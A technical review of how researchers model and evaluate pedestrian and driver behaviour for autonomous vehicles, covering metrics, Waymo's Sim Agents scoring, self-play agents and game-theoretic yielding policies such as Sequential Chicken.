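Johora and Müller (2018), in *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces*, included courtesy in a model of a street without priority rules. The model treats a conflict as a game in which the faster car's driver leads and the others respond. The payoffs depend partly on how many times a driver has already given way, so a driver may eventually stop giving way. They simulated 117 conflicts filmed in Hamburg but could not check the courtesy between drivers, because they had no recordings of it. They used trial and error to set the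 limit on how often a driver gives way. They had too few real encounters on which to base the payoff values, and doubted that those values would hold in more complex situations.

*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) instead uses INTERACTION, a public collection of filmed traffic, to model drivers who continuously adjust to one another. According to the paper, earlier models need tuning for each junction and can miss creeping and step-by-step yielding. Its model replaces the drivers' separate aims with a single shared function whose best value is an equilibrium, which makes the game much easier to solve. Like other continuous games, it assumes that drivers keep optimising, but the drivers in the merging experiment chose an acceleration and held it. It is unclear whether people do the same at junctions, since that experiment had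 no turning and no priority.

The most dangerous case is when a driver takes priority against the rules. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models a driver who acts to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce uncertainty about what others will do. The researchers tested the model against people in a Canadian driving simulator who approached a junction on a green light. Another car turned right into their lane without slowing, and would have hit them after 3.4 s. In each version of the scenario, the researchers compared 96 simulated drivers with 26 human drivers, without tuning the model to these people. The other car followed a fixed path and could not respond, so the test covers how a driver avoids a collision but not how two drivers negotiate priority.

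## Checking that a model behaves as people do

Siebinga and colleagues checked their merging model only on the drivers they had fitted it to. A developer also needs to know how well a model predicts the behavior of new people, at other sites, and when the vehicle's own movements change what people do. A vehicle that plans with a wrong model may pull out in front of someone who won't yield. If the same model also controls the simulated people in the vehicle's tests, the tests won't reveal the mistake.

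### Mechanisms or recorded traffic

Most of the models described so far are mechanistic, meaning they start from a theory of how people perceive and decide. To build a learned model, developers instead adjust a neural network's weights until it continues thousands of recorded trajectories roughly as the real road users did.

The best argument for building mechanisms into a model is that a developer can inspect them. If a simulated driver brakes too late, the developer can check whether the cause is the risk threshold or the visual noise. Mechanisms also let a model make predictions where data are scarce. Few recordings show somebody stepping out one second before a car arrives, but a model of a pedestrian who misjudges distance and wants to avoid a collision can still predict what happens. That prediction may be wrong.

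Learned models cover far more situations than the 2023 model by Markkula and colleagues, which handles two road users on straight paths at right angles. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, has about 500,000 training scenarios of 9 s each, with cars, cyclists and pedestrians on real road layouts. A network trained on it produces some behaviour for every road user in almost any scene.

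Ruofeng Wang and colleagues compared published pedestrian models against ten known crossing behaviours. They credit a logistic model with three, a model based on computational rationality with four, and deep-learning predictors with one. Of these, they credit only the deep-learning predictors with working across different traffic settings. They counted what earlier papers had shown, so a deep-learning predictor may reproduce behaviours that nobody has looked for.

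### Why a small trajectory error can mislead

Developers usually compare learned models by the distance between predicted and actual positions. The average displacement error is the average of these distances. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count more.

Suppose half the pedestrians at a kerb cross a 3.5 m lane in the next 2.5 s and half stay put, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Always predicting "crosses" or always predicting "waits" gives an RMSE of 2.5 m. Predicting that everybody will be standing in the middle of the lane, 1.75 m out, gives the smallest RMSE of the three, 1.75 m, even though almost nobody does that.

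RMSE can also be worse for a model that predicts rare courtesies at the right rate than for one that never predicts them. If one highway driver in ten moves over a lane for a merging car, a model that never predicts this has a sideways RMSE of 1.1 m. A model that predicts it for one driver in ten, chosen at random, has an RMSE of 1.5 m.

In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in three models' predictions of real traffic. The models received 3 s of each vehicle's movement and predicted the next 5 s. The data came from NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings, and covered two highways, US 101 and the more congested Interstate 80.

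| Model | How it predicts | RMSE after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| CSP-LSTM | A neural network uses the past movement of the vehicle and its neighbours | 4.49 m |
| IPBT | A network weighs candidate paths and revises them where vehicles would collide | 5.62 m |
| BIP-KM | An algorithm infers each vehicle's goal from its own movement and ignores the others | 6.21 m |

All three models reproduced almost perfectly which car reached the merge point first. BIP-KM did so without considering the other car, so speeds and distances alone seem enough to produce this result. Matching it is therefore poor evidence that a model captures interaction.

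The models did worse on courtesy lane changes, in which a highway driver moves over for a merging car. On US 101, in the analysis that looked back 5 s from the merge, drivers changed lane significantly more often when the two cars would have arrived within a second of each other. None of the models reproduced this difference. CSP-LSTM, which had the smallest error, predicted the fewest of these lane changes on both highways. Vehicles in the models' predictions also came within 0.3 m of other vehicles more often than real drivers did.

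The evidence for the human pattern itself is weak. The pattern was significant in one of ten comparisons, with a p-value of 0.037, and ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 31% of the time. The researchers also used only each model's most likely prediction. This leaves out a lane change that a model rates at 30%, so even a model with the right probabilities could fail. The more general finding, that the ranking by error did not match the ranking by behaviour, is safer.

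Many later learned models generate a range of possible futures, so training no longer pushes them to predict a pedestrian in mid-lane, but their averages can still mislead. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the merging task of Siebinga and colleagues. Each simulated car had its own copy of the model, which received the positions and speeds once a second and returned a plan of accelerations. Neither model was trained on the task.

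Both language models reproduced four of five human patterns, including the held accelerations and the advantage of the car that is ahead. Neither reproduced the fifth, that a faster car with the same projected lead is less likely to go first. Speed had no detectable effect with o3, and with Gemini the faster car was more likely to go first.

Gemini collided in 25% of trials, compared with 3% for people, even though its average gap at the merge point matched the human average to within a centimetre. The average leaves out trials that ended in a collision. The o3 model never collided but left gaps more than twice as long as people's. Changes to the prompt affected the two models differently, and removing the instruction to drive like a human cut Gemini's collisions to 15%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to check each model and prompt separately.

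### A cognitive model as a predictor

Researchers built the mechanistic models mostly to explain behaviour. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one of them could also predict it. The study used a two-vehicle version of the 2023 model by Markkula and colleagues to forecast whether a driver without priority would go in front of another car.

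The researchers used three datasets: left turns across oncoming traffic in a driving simulator, drone recordings of German roundabouts, and a simulated junction where two roads cross at right angles. The models used for comparison were Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts trajectories, and logistic regression. For ten tests, the researchers split the data at random. For an eleventh, they put the most surprising decisions (the smallest accepted gaps and the largest rejected ones) in the test set.

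At the roundabouts, the cognitive model's average displacement error was 1.08 m, compared with 1.43 m for Trajectron++ and 1.33 m for logistic regression. Its error was also smaller than that of Trajectron++ on the other two datasets when the data were split at random. But the cognitive model supplied only the decision and its timing, and two Trajectron++ networks turned these into paths, so the smaller errors are those of the two kinds of model combined.

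The results are mixed for surprising decisions, where a mechanism should help most. The cognitive model was significantly better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons that did not involve displacement. It was never significantly better than Trajectron++, and it was worse in two of the six such comparisons from the left turns and roundabouts. Trajectron++ was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers limited its input to two vehicles at two moments, which is all the cognitive model can use.

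In another test, they switched off half of the model, so that the car with priority kept its speed. On the surprising decisions, this simpler version was significantly better in 22% of comparisons and worse in 7%. The mutual reasoning that explains short-stopping seems to add little to a forecast of who accepts a gap. It may matter more when the car with priority is an autonomous vehicle that has to predict the effect of its own braking.

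### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated traffic

All of these forecasts test prediction, but a simulator needs agents that keep reacting for as long as the scene runs. In such a closed loop, each step depends on what every agent did in the step before, so small errors can build up. The standard public test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. Under the rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement, and submit 32 versions of the next 8 seconds, covering every car, pedestrian and cyclist, including the vehicle that made the recording.

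The realism score measures how probable the real outcome is, based on the 32 simulated versions. For each feature of the traffic, such as speed, the scoring software builds a histogram from the versions and looks up how often the real value occurred in them. If a real car did not collide, and the simulated car avoided a collision in 30 of the 32 versions, the likelihood for that feature is about 0.94. The score is a weighted average of the likelihoods for all the features, and higher is better.

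The 2025 rules use ten features. Four describe movement, three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three concern the road (leaving it, distance to its edge and running a red light). The red-light feature was new that year. None of them records who went first or whether anyone yielded.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score itself. Collisions and leaving the road made up half of its nine-feature form. Cornelisse submitted real trajectories from recordings without either event as all 32 versions, and they scored 0.82. Adding one collision to every version cut this to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single version barely changed the score, because it counts only whether a version contains a collision. It also doesn't measure when events happen, which is most of what matters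 at a merge.

Errors in the recordings are another problem. In a random sample of 5,000 scenarios, 4.2% of the human trajectories appeared to include a collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road, apparently mostly because of labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied the human trajectories exactly, except that it never collided or left the road, scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

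The scores below come from different years' rules and different sets of scenes, so small differences mean little.

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of real trajectories, on scenes without collisions | 0.82 |
| SMART-R1, a learned model from 2025 | 0.786 |
| Exact copy without the recorded collisions and road departures | 0.72 |
| CNeVA, a learned model whose behaviour the user can adjust, from 2026 | 0.7145 |
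| SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, under the 2024 rules | 0.653 |
| Random movement | 0.454 |

The first, third and last figures are from Cornelisse. The SUMO score is from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents CNeVA and attributes most of CNeVA's gap to the leaders to collisions and cars leaving the road. The SMART-R1 score is from Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party listing in which the ten best entries are within 0.4 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Readers cannot tell from the score which of those ten is best at yielding.

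Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal contest for 2026, though the leaderboards remain open. Researchers have added their own checks. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations alongside the realism score, and leaves out parked vehicles, which are easy to simulate. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) scores longer simulations on behaviour and on how many road users enter and leave the scene. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores differ, so 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.53 rather than 0.6.

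### Traffic agents that learn by self-play

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent practises against copies of itself. It needs no recordings of human driving and can produce decades of experience in hours. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) measures such agents by whether they reach their destination, collide or leave the road. These measures show how well the agents drive, but not whether they drive like people.

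Agents trained with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that people do not share. The merging game described earlier had two stable outcomes, one with each driver going first. Self-play can lead to either, and an agent trained on the wrong convention will merge smoothly with its copies but badly with people. One remedy is to write more rewards by hand. GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, needed nine separately tuned rewards. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards agents for staying close to a large model trained on human driving.

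In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data an agent needs to drive like a person. They trained a small model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, about 200 scenarios. Then they trained a new agent by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The agent gained a point for reaching its destination, lost one for a collision or leaving the road, and was penalized when its choices differed from what the imitation model would have done in the same situation.

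| | Self-play alone | Self-play and 30 minutes of human data | SMART, imitating 52 days of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions it caused among recorded road users | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Collisions among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

SMART predicts movement step by step, much as a language model predicts words. It resembles people most closely on the realism score, but collides most when all the traffic is SMART agents. With human data, self-play agents took an average of 6.4 s to reach their destination instead of 3.8 s, and in the videos they kept longer following distances and yielded at intersections.

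The recorded road users in this test follow their paths whatever the agent does. Because they cannot slow down for the agent or misread it, a low collision rate shows that it fits around human behaviour, but not that people would understand it. In the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the rate of collisions the agent caused rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some recorded drivers cut in so abruptly that the agent could not have avoided a collision.

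*SHRED* (2026) extends self-play to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own way of moving and its own rewards. This addresses a gap in GIGAFLOW, whose pedestrians moved according to the same equations as its cars. *SHRED* uses no human demonstrations, so how humanlike its pedestrians are depends on the rewards.

### Hybrids for dangerous encounters

One kind of hybrid combines self-play with a little human data. Another is the pedestrian that Ruofeng Wang and colleagues trained in CARLA, which learned its behaviour within human limits. A third kind starts from real near-misses and adds simulated ones, because ordinary recordings contain so few.

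In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained driver and pedestrian agents on 336 recorded encounters, then continued training them in the CARLA simulator. The agents took control whenever a variant of time to collision fell below 5 s. This produced 198,157 simulated encounters at two intersections. In their tests, the severity of the simulated conflicts statistically matched that of the recorded ones, and people could not tell the simulated evasive movements from real ones.

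The threshold is a loose definition of danger. A car at 50 km/h that is 5 s away can stop by braking gently, at 1.4 m/s², so many of the 336 encounters were probably not close calls. Those encounters are also the only source of human data for the 198,157 episodes. The simulation can vary the speeds and angles, but the agents had no human examples for any emergency behavior missing from the recordings.

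### Moving a model to another site or country

A model that fits one street may fail on another because yielding varies so much between streets. For example, a model fitted to the Munich zebra crossing would have pedestrians expect drivers to yield, which drivers at the other sites in that study rarely did.

In *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, Johora, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested one model on scenarios from three countries: 103 from a shared street in Hamburg, 30 from a university campus in Dalian, China, and 26 staged in a university parking lot in Ohio. The model simulates each person as drawn towards a destination and pushed away from obstacles, and uses game theory to settle the harder conflicts.

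The researchers had to add behaviours to the model to cover the new places, because cars in Dalian sometimes swerved around pedestrians and cars in Ohio met pedestrians head-on or drove up behind them. They also recalibrated the parameters, since road users in Dalian kept smaller distances. The extended model performed satisfactorily on all three data sets. The model's structure therefore worked in the new places once extended, but the study gives no reason to expect the parameter values from Hamburg to work in Dalian.

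*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play, in which a driving agent practices against copies of itself, to adapt the agent to a new city. This can teach it unfamiliar junctions without local recordings. But self-play alone cannot show whether the city's drivers stop at zebra crossings, so someone still has to observe them.

### A procedure for checking a model

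A developer can turn these results into a routine.

1. List the phenomena the model must show before running it, with a size and a tolerance for each. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the list might include the share of people who accept each time gap, how much sooner they set off when a car brakes early, and how many turn back. For a merge, it should include how often highway drivers move over. The direction of an effect is too weak a test, as the collision rate of the CARLA pedestrian showed.

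2. Run the model in closed loop, against recorded people, against copies of itself and against the vehicle's own driving software. SMART would have looked much safer without the test against copies.

3. Hold out whole sites, including at least one in another city or country. A random division of the data puts the same junction into both training and testing. Report the results before and after refitting, because the difference shows how much local data each new city will require.

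4. Score rare and dangerous encounters separately. If one encounter in a hundred is dangerous, a model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is 99% accurate. The smallest accepted gaps and largest rejected ones make a good first test set, followed by recorded near-misses. Count collisions separately from average gaps, since Gemini's average was nearly perfect.

5. State where nobody should use the model. Markkula and colleagues, for example, tested their pedestrian model only against young adults crossing alone. Until somebody tests it on children, older people and groups, a developer should not use it to decide how a vehicle approaches a school.

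## Deciding when the vehicle yields and when it goes

A pedestrian model might forecast a 46% chance that a person at the kerb will step out. The developer still has to decide how the vehicle responds, and there are four main policies.

| Policy | How the vehicle decides | What it does at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | It gives way to anyone who may enter the conflict space | Brakes as soon as the pedestrian seems to want to cross |
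| Predict, then plan | It forecasts the other's path, treats the forecast as fixed and plans around it | Brakes if the forecast puts the pedestrian in the road |
| Interaction-aware planner | It forecasts how the other would respond to each thing it might do | Compares braking, which would bring the pedestrian out, with holding its speed, which would probably keep them at the kerb |
| Game-theoretic policy | It treats the other as a player who also reasons about the vehicle | Often yields, but sometimes refuses to |

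### Always yielding, and the freezing robot

The best argument for always yielding is that a collision could kill the pedestrian, while yielding delays the car's passengers by about 1.6 s if the car brakes gently and then accelerates back to 50 km/h at 1.5 m/s². Always yielding also requires very little information about the pedestrian. Researchers have mostly tested their pedestrian models on attentive adults, but a vehicle that yields to everybody does not have to detect whether someone is an adult, a child or drunk.

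A car that always yields to pedestrians waits much longer as the street gets busier. Suppose pedestrians step into a crossing at random moments, at an average rate of r per second, and the car needs t seconds in which nobody steps out. Its average wait is (e^(rt) − rt − 1)/r. If the car needs 3 s, it waits about 4 s when one pedestrian arrives every two seconds, 16 s at one per second, and more than three minutes at two per second.

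A vehicle that yields too cautiously may stop moving altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) traces the term to Trautman and Krause in 2010. One cause is that the vehicle allows for every place a person might go. Someone who could walk in any direction at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within a circle of radius 4.2 m after three seconds, and in a crowd these circles overlap until no free path remains.

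*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work arguing that a robot can freeze even if it forecasts everyone's path exactly. People in a crowd make room for somebody who walks into it, but a robot that doesn't account for this cooperation can't plan to use the gap that its own movement would open. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method for steering a robot away from areas where it might get stuck. The robot froze less often than with other methods, but the paper says the method cannot prevent freezing altogether without human cooperation.

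### Do people exploit vehicles that always stop?

A crowd can unintentionally keep a cautious robot from moving. The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted that people would also stop autonomous vehicles deliberately, because stepping out is the best choice at every encounter if they know the vehicles always stop. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* explains the reasoning and adds that the vehicle must have enough distance to brake. At 50 km/h, for example, nobody can safely step out in front of a car that is less than a second away.

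*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models the prediction as a game between a vehicle and a cyclist at a zebra crossing. The cyclist gets 20 points for riding across while the vehicle stops, 3 points if both stop, and −500 for being hit. Because stopping is always the autonomous vehicle's best action, the cyclist always rides. In front of a human driver, who might not stop, the cyclist gives way 94% of the time. The researchers chose the payoffs themselves, so the game shows how exploitation could arise but not how common it will be.

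Some evidence supports the prediction. In European trials of automated minibuses that stopped for anyone in their path, some pedestrians seemed to learn this within days and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours according to *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021). Drivers may do something similar. In a field experiment, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met an autonomous vehicle, and attributed this to the vehicle's defensive driving. Other studies also found closer following, but it might only mean that people trust the vehicle to drive predictably.

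Other evidence suggests the opposite. Researchers coded 516 interactions in more than 22 hours of minibus video from Trikala in Greece and La Rochelle in France. A pedestrian or cyclist tested the vehicle in only five of them. In 37, another road user stopped to let the minibus go first. In Trikala this happened more often than expected at zebra crossings, where the pedestrian had priority.

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) also reports that pedestrians yielded more often to autonomous vehicles than to human-driven ones. The researchers suggest that people are wary of unfamiliar vehicles. Speed also mattered a lot. When the autonomous vehicle was moving faster than 3.5 m/s and the pedestrian slower than 1.9 m/s, the pedestrian yielded in 73.6% of encounters.

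So far, people do seem to exploit autonomous vehicles' caution, but far too rarely to leave a vehicle stuck. Millard-Ball's prediction, though, is about people who have had time to learn how the vehicles behave, and most people in these studies had little experience of them. If pedestrians stay at the kerb because they are wary, that wariness may fade with experience.

### Predicting first, then planning

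If a vehicle predicts what others will do and then plans its own path, it yields only when the prediction shows a conflict. The main advantage of this approach is that developers can test the two parts separately, checking the predictions against recordings and the planner against the predictions. The vehicle also never relies on persuading anyone to give way. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) found in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* that predicting pedestrians' paths was increasingly well understood, while models that also account for how pedestrians respond to the vehicle were still at an early stage.

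The policy depends on an accurate forecast, and it can fail by being too timid or too bold. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports both failures in tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In one case, the vehicle had a green light to turn left but yielded to a car on the crossing road that faced a red light, because it predicted that the car would continue at its present speed. At roundabouts, the system did not slow for aggressive drivers who were about to enter, because it had priority. It responded only once they were in its path, which led to multiple crashes.

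### Planners that expect to influence the other driver

An interaction-aware planner predicts how the other person would respond to each of its possible actions. The 2023 model by Markkula and colleagues works the same way, but it was built to explain human behavior rather than to control a vehicle.

The merge from the section on drivers shows the difference. With the same invented payoffs, if the ramp car merges, it loses nothing when the highway driver gives way and 10 points when they collide. If it holds back, it loses 1.1 points when the highway driver keeps going and 3.1 when both brake. Suppose the ramp car is a predict-then-plan vehicle and forecasts a 50% chance that the highway driver gives way. It would then lose 5.0 points on average by merging and 2.1 by holding back, so it holds back.

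Now suppose the planner expects the highway driver to give way 90% of the time if the ramp car speeds up and edges ahead, and 10% of the time if the ramp car brakes. The penalty is 1.0 for merging and 1.3 for holding back, so the ramp car merges. The strongest argument for such planners is that they find openings that exist only if the vehicle acts.

The vehicle may merge when it should brake if it overestimates the chance that the highway driver will give way. If the true chance is 85%, merging has an expected penalty of 1.5 points, and the vehicle should have braked. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points instead of 10, the planner has to be 99.87% sure that the driver will give way before it merges. No model described so far comes near that accuracy. In practice, the vehicle can reduce the risk by edging ahead early, watching the response and backing out if the other driver does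 not slow.

Sadigh and colleagues introduced one of the most influential of these planners in 2016. They assumed that a human driver would respond to the vehicle's plan in whatever way best suited the driver's preferences, which they inferred from recorded driving. The planner then chose the plan with the best predicted result after that response. It merged in front of people to make them slow down, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first, although nobody had programmed either manoeuvre as a signal.

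Drivers differ in how much they care about others, and Schwarting and colleagues built this into a planner in 2019. They gave each driver an angle φ, called social value orientation, and assumed that the driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

A driver whose angle φ is 0° is purely selfish, and one at 45° weighs their own interests and the other driver's equally. In the merge, the highway driver loses 1.3 points by giving way, and the ramp car loses 1.1 if the highway driver doesn't. The highway driver therefore gives way only if φ is above about 50°, meaning they care slightly more about the stranger than about themselves. The planner estimates φ from how the driver has been moving. Including φ cut errors in predicting human trajectories by 25% in a study that used recorded American highway traffic and simulations of merges and left turns.

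The merging planner that Zhang, Han and Grammatico published in 2025 prepares separate ways to continue for different things the other driver may do. *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies interaction-aware planning to mixed urban traffic. Like other model predictive methods, its planner plans a short way ahead and keeps revising the plan.

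Self-play can also teach a vehicle how others respond to it, without an explicit model of a person. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a policy trained this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for the pedestrian in 14% of cases, passed in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. Passing behind a pedestrian may be safe and quick, but someone who expects the car to stop might hesitate in the middle of its path. At junctions with a stop line, the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. Training included no explicit reward for yielding at stop lines, and the policy evidently did not learn the rule without one.

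### What drivers make of an interaction-aware planner

Researchers usually test these planners on simulated drivers, and often report only the vehicle's own speed and safety margins. The study by Sadigh and colleagues included only eight people. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov tested an adapted version of the same controller on 20 drivers in virtual reality.

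The drivers took part in pairs. Each did 40 merges, half against the other participant and half against the controller, sometimes on the highway and sometimes on the ramp. The researchers told them they would meet only each other.

| | Against a person | Against the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 (about 1% of trials) | 11 (about 3%) |
| Time spent looking at the other car | Shorter | Significantly longer |
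| Feeling of safety after the merge | Safe more often | Safe less often, unsafe more often |

The researchers describe the controller's merging outcomes as close to those of people, but drivers on the ramp merged ahead of the controller significantly less often than ahead of a person. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, but there were only 14 collisions in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

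Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that some cars behaved differently, although nobody had mentioned automation. One said that the green car, which the controller drove, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others called the controller's cars aggressive, reckless or unpredictable. Seven of the 13 became more cautious around these cars, and five sped up or overtook to get away from them. A planner designed to predict one typical response to the car's movements would be wrong about one group or the other.

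Most participants in the study were students and researchers at one Dutch university, and the simulator had no mirrors. Scarì and colleagues retuned the controller for their setup, so the original may not have the same faults. They treat looking longer at the other car as a sign of mental workload, though this might partly reflect curiosity about an odd car. Even so, developers who measured only who went first would have concluded that the controller merged about as well as people do.

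### Refusing to yield, worked in seconds

Some researchers argue that an autonomous vehicle must be able to assert priority as human drivers do, because pedestrians have no reason to wait for a vehicle that always yields. Game theory can be used to calculate how often the vehicle should assert priority.

Suppose yielding delays either side by T seconds whatever the other does, and a collision is as bad for each as a delay of C seconds. A side that goes while the other yields loses nothing. If the vehicle goes with probability q, a pedestrian who goes loses qC seconds on average, while one who yields loses T. The two choices are equally good for the pedestrian when qC = T, or q = T/C. The same reasoning applies to the vehicle, so when both go with probability T/C, neither can do better by changing its own probability alone.

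| Cost of yielding | Cost of a collision | Chance that each goes | Chance that both yield | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 s | 33% | 44% | 11% |
| 1 s | 100 s | 1% | 98% | 0.01% |
| 1 s | 1,000,000 s (about 12 days) | 0.0001% | Almost certain | One in a trillion |

If a collision is as bad as it is in real life, the threat needed is tiny. But the vehicle gains nothing from the equilibrium. A player willing to choose at random must expect the same loss from both options, so the vehicle loses T on average, just as it would by always yielding. The risk of collisions cancels out the time it saves by sometimes going first. The pedestrian is worse off than if the vehicle always yielded, losing T instead of nothing.

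A policy of sometimes not braking helps the vehicle go first only if pedestrians know about it in advance. Suppose they consider a collision as bad as a 100 s delay and know that the vehicle will fail to brake for 2% of people who step out in front of it. Stepping out is then as bad, on average, as a 2 s delay. Waiting delays them by only 1 s, so they wait, and the vehicle goes first without hitting anybody. This best case for a game-theoretic policy assumes that everybody knows the policy and has seen the vehicle. A child, or an adult looking at a phone, steps out anyway and has a 2% chance of being hit.

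### Sequential Chicken

Real encounters last several seconds, and either side can change its decision. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) therefore models an encounter as a series of games called Sequential Chicken. The model divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one square, or FAST, which moves them two. They collide if both are at or next to the point where the paths cross.

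If the vehicle is y squares from that point and the pedestrian x squares, the value of the situation, v(y, x), is the value of this game:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Vehicle FAST** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Each entry is the value of the game that starts one turn later. Neither player can stop, so every sequence of moves ends with one of them passing or with a collision. A computer starts from those endings and works backwards to calculate the values.

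A simplified version shows how the numbers behave. Suppose slowing costs T seconds, and the order is settled as soon as one player slows and the other does not. If both do the same thing, they play again one turn closer, and if the turns run out, they collide. Let L be what each expects to lose if this turn settles nothing. Going costs L if the other also goes, and nothing if the other slows. Slowing costs T, plus L if the other slows too. The two choices are equally good when each player slows with probability 1/2 − T/(2L), and the expected loss at the start of the turn is then (L + T)/2. On the last turn L is the cost of the collision, and the formula gives its value for each turn before that. With T = 1 s, the chance that each player slows on a given turn is:

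| Turns left | Collision costs 100 s | Collision costs 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 22% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 46% | 10% |
| 2 | 49% | 25% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 33% |

The chance rises towards a half as the two get closer, as it does in the full model. People who think a collision matters less give way later.

In the game modelled in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), with ten turns left and a collision penalty of 100 s, each side goes first about half the time. That is far better for the vehicle than never going first, but about one encounter in 240 ends in a collision. Much of that risk comes from the rule that neither player can stop, because two players who both slow on the last turn still collide. A real car and pedestrian would both stop for a moment and then work out who goes first. Soni and Fox leave out stopping to keep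 the games finite.

The model also has to account for pedestrians being much easier to hurt. According to Soni and Fox, when the two players are unequal, the stronger one yields less and wins more often. In the single-round game, by contrast, the vehicle goes with probability T/C, where C is the pedestrian's loss in a collision, so it goes less often when the injury would be worse. How much protection the weaker side gets seems to depend on how the modeller solves the game.

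### The 2026 experiment with a real vehicle

Earlier experiments gave very different estimates of C. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, their behaviour implied that a collision cost about 3 s. In virtual reality, with a car approaching, the cost was close to infinite. Camara, Dickinson and Fox suggest that people in the laboratory were trying to win a game, while those in virtual reality feared being hit. The virtual reality participants also preferred a vehicle that decided quickly.

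Soni and Fox then ran the first test with a physical vehicle, OpenPodcar2, a small open-source car that carries one passenger. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. The car drove in a straight line, and whenever it and the pedestrian were due to arrive together, it chose between full and half speed every half second. It drew each choice from the Sequential Chicken solution for a collision penalty of 100 s.

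Safety rules limited the car to 0.2 m/s, so it needed more than 20 s to cover the 4.3 m to the crossing point. To match the car's pace, participants took small steps on a grid of tiles, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. The passenger held a switch that cut the motors when released. If the passenger stopped the car because someone was at risk, the participant counted as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

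Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive together. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. Between 4 m and 1 m from the crossing point, pedestrians gave way more often as they got closer, and the model fitted this well, with a best-fitting collision cost of 3 s. Within 1 m, almost all pedestrians yielded, whereas the model predicts that they would yield about half the time.

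The 57% is weak evidence of whether the policy unfreezes a vehicle. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer if the pedestrian had gone first and further away if the car had, which pushes the result towards an even split. The experiment also had no comparison with a car that always yields.

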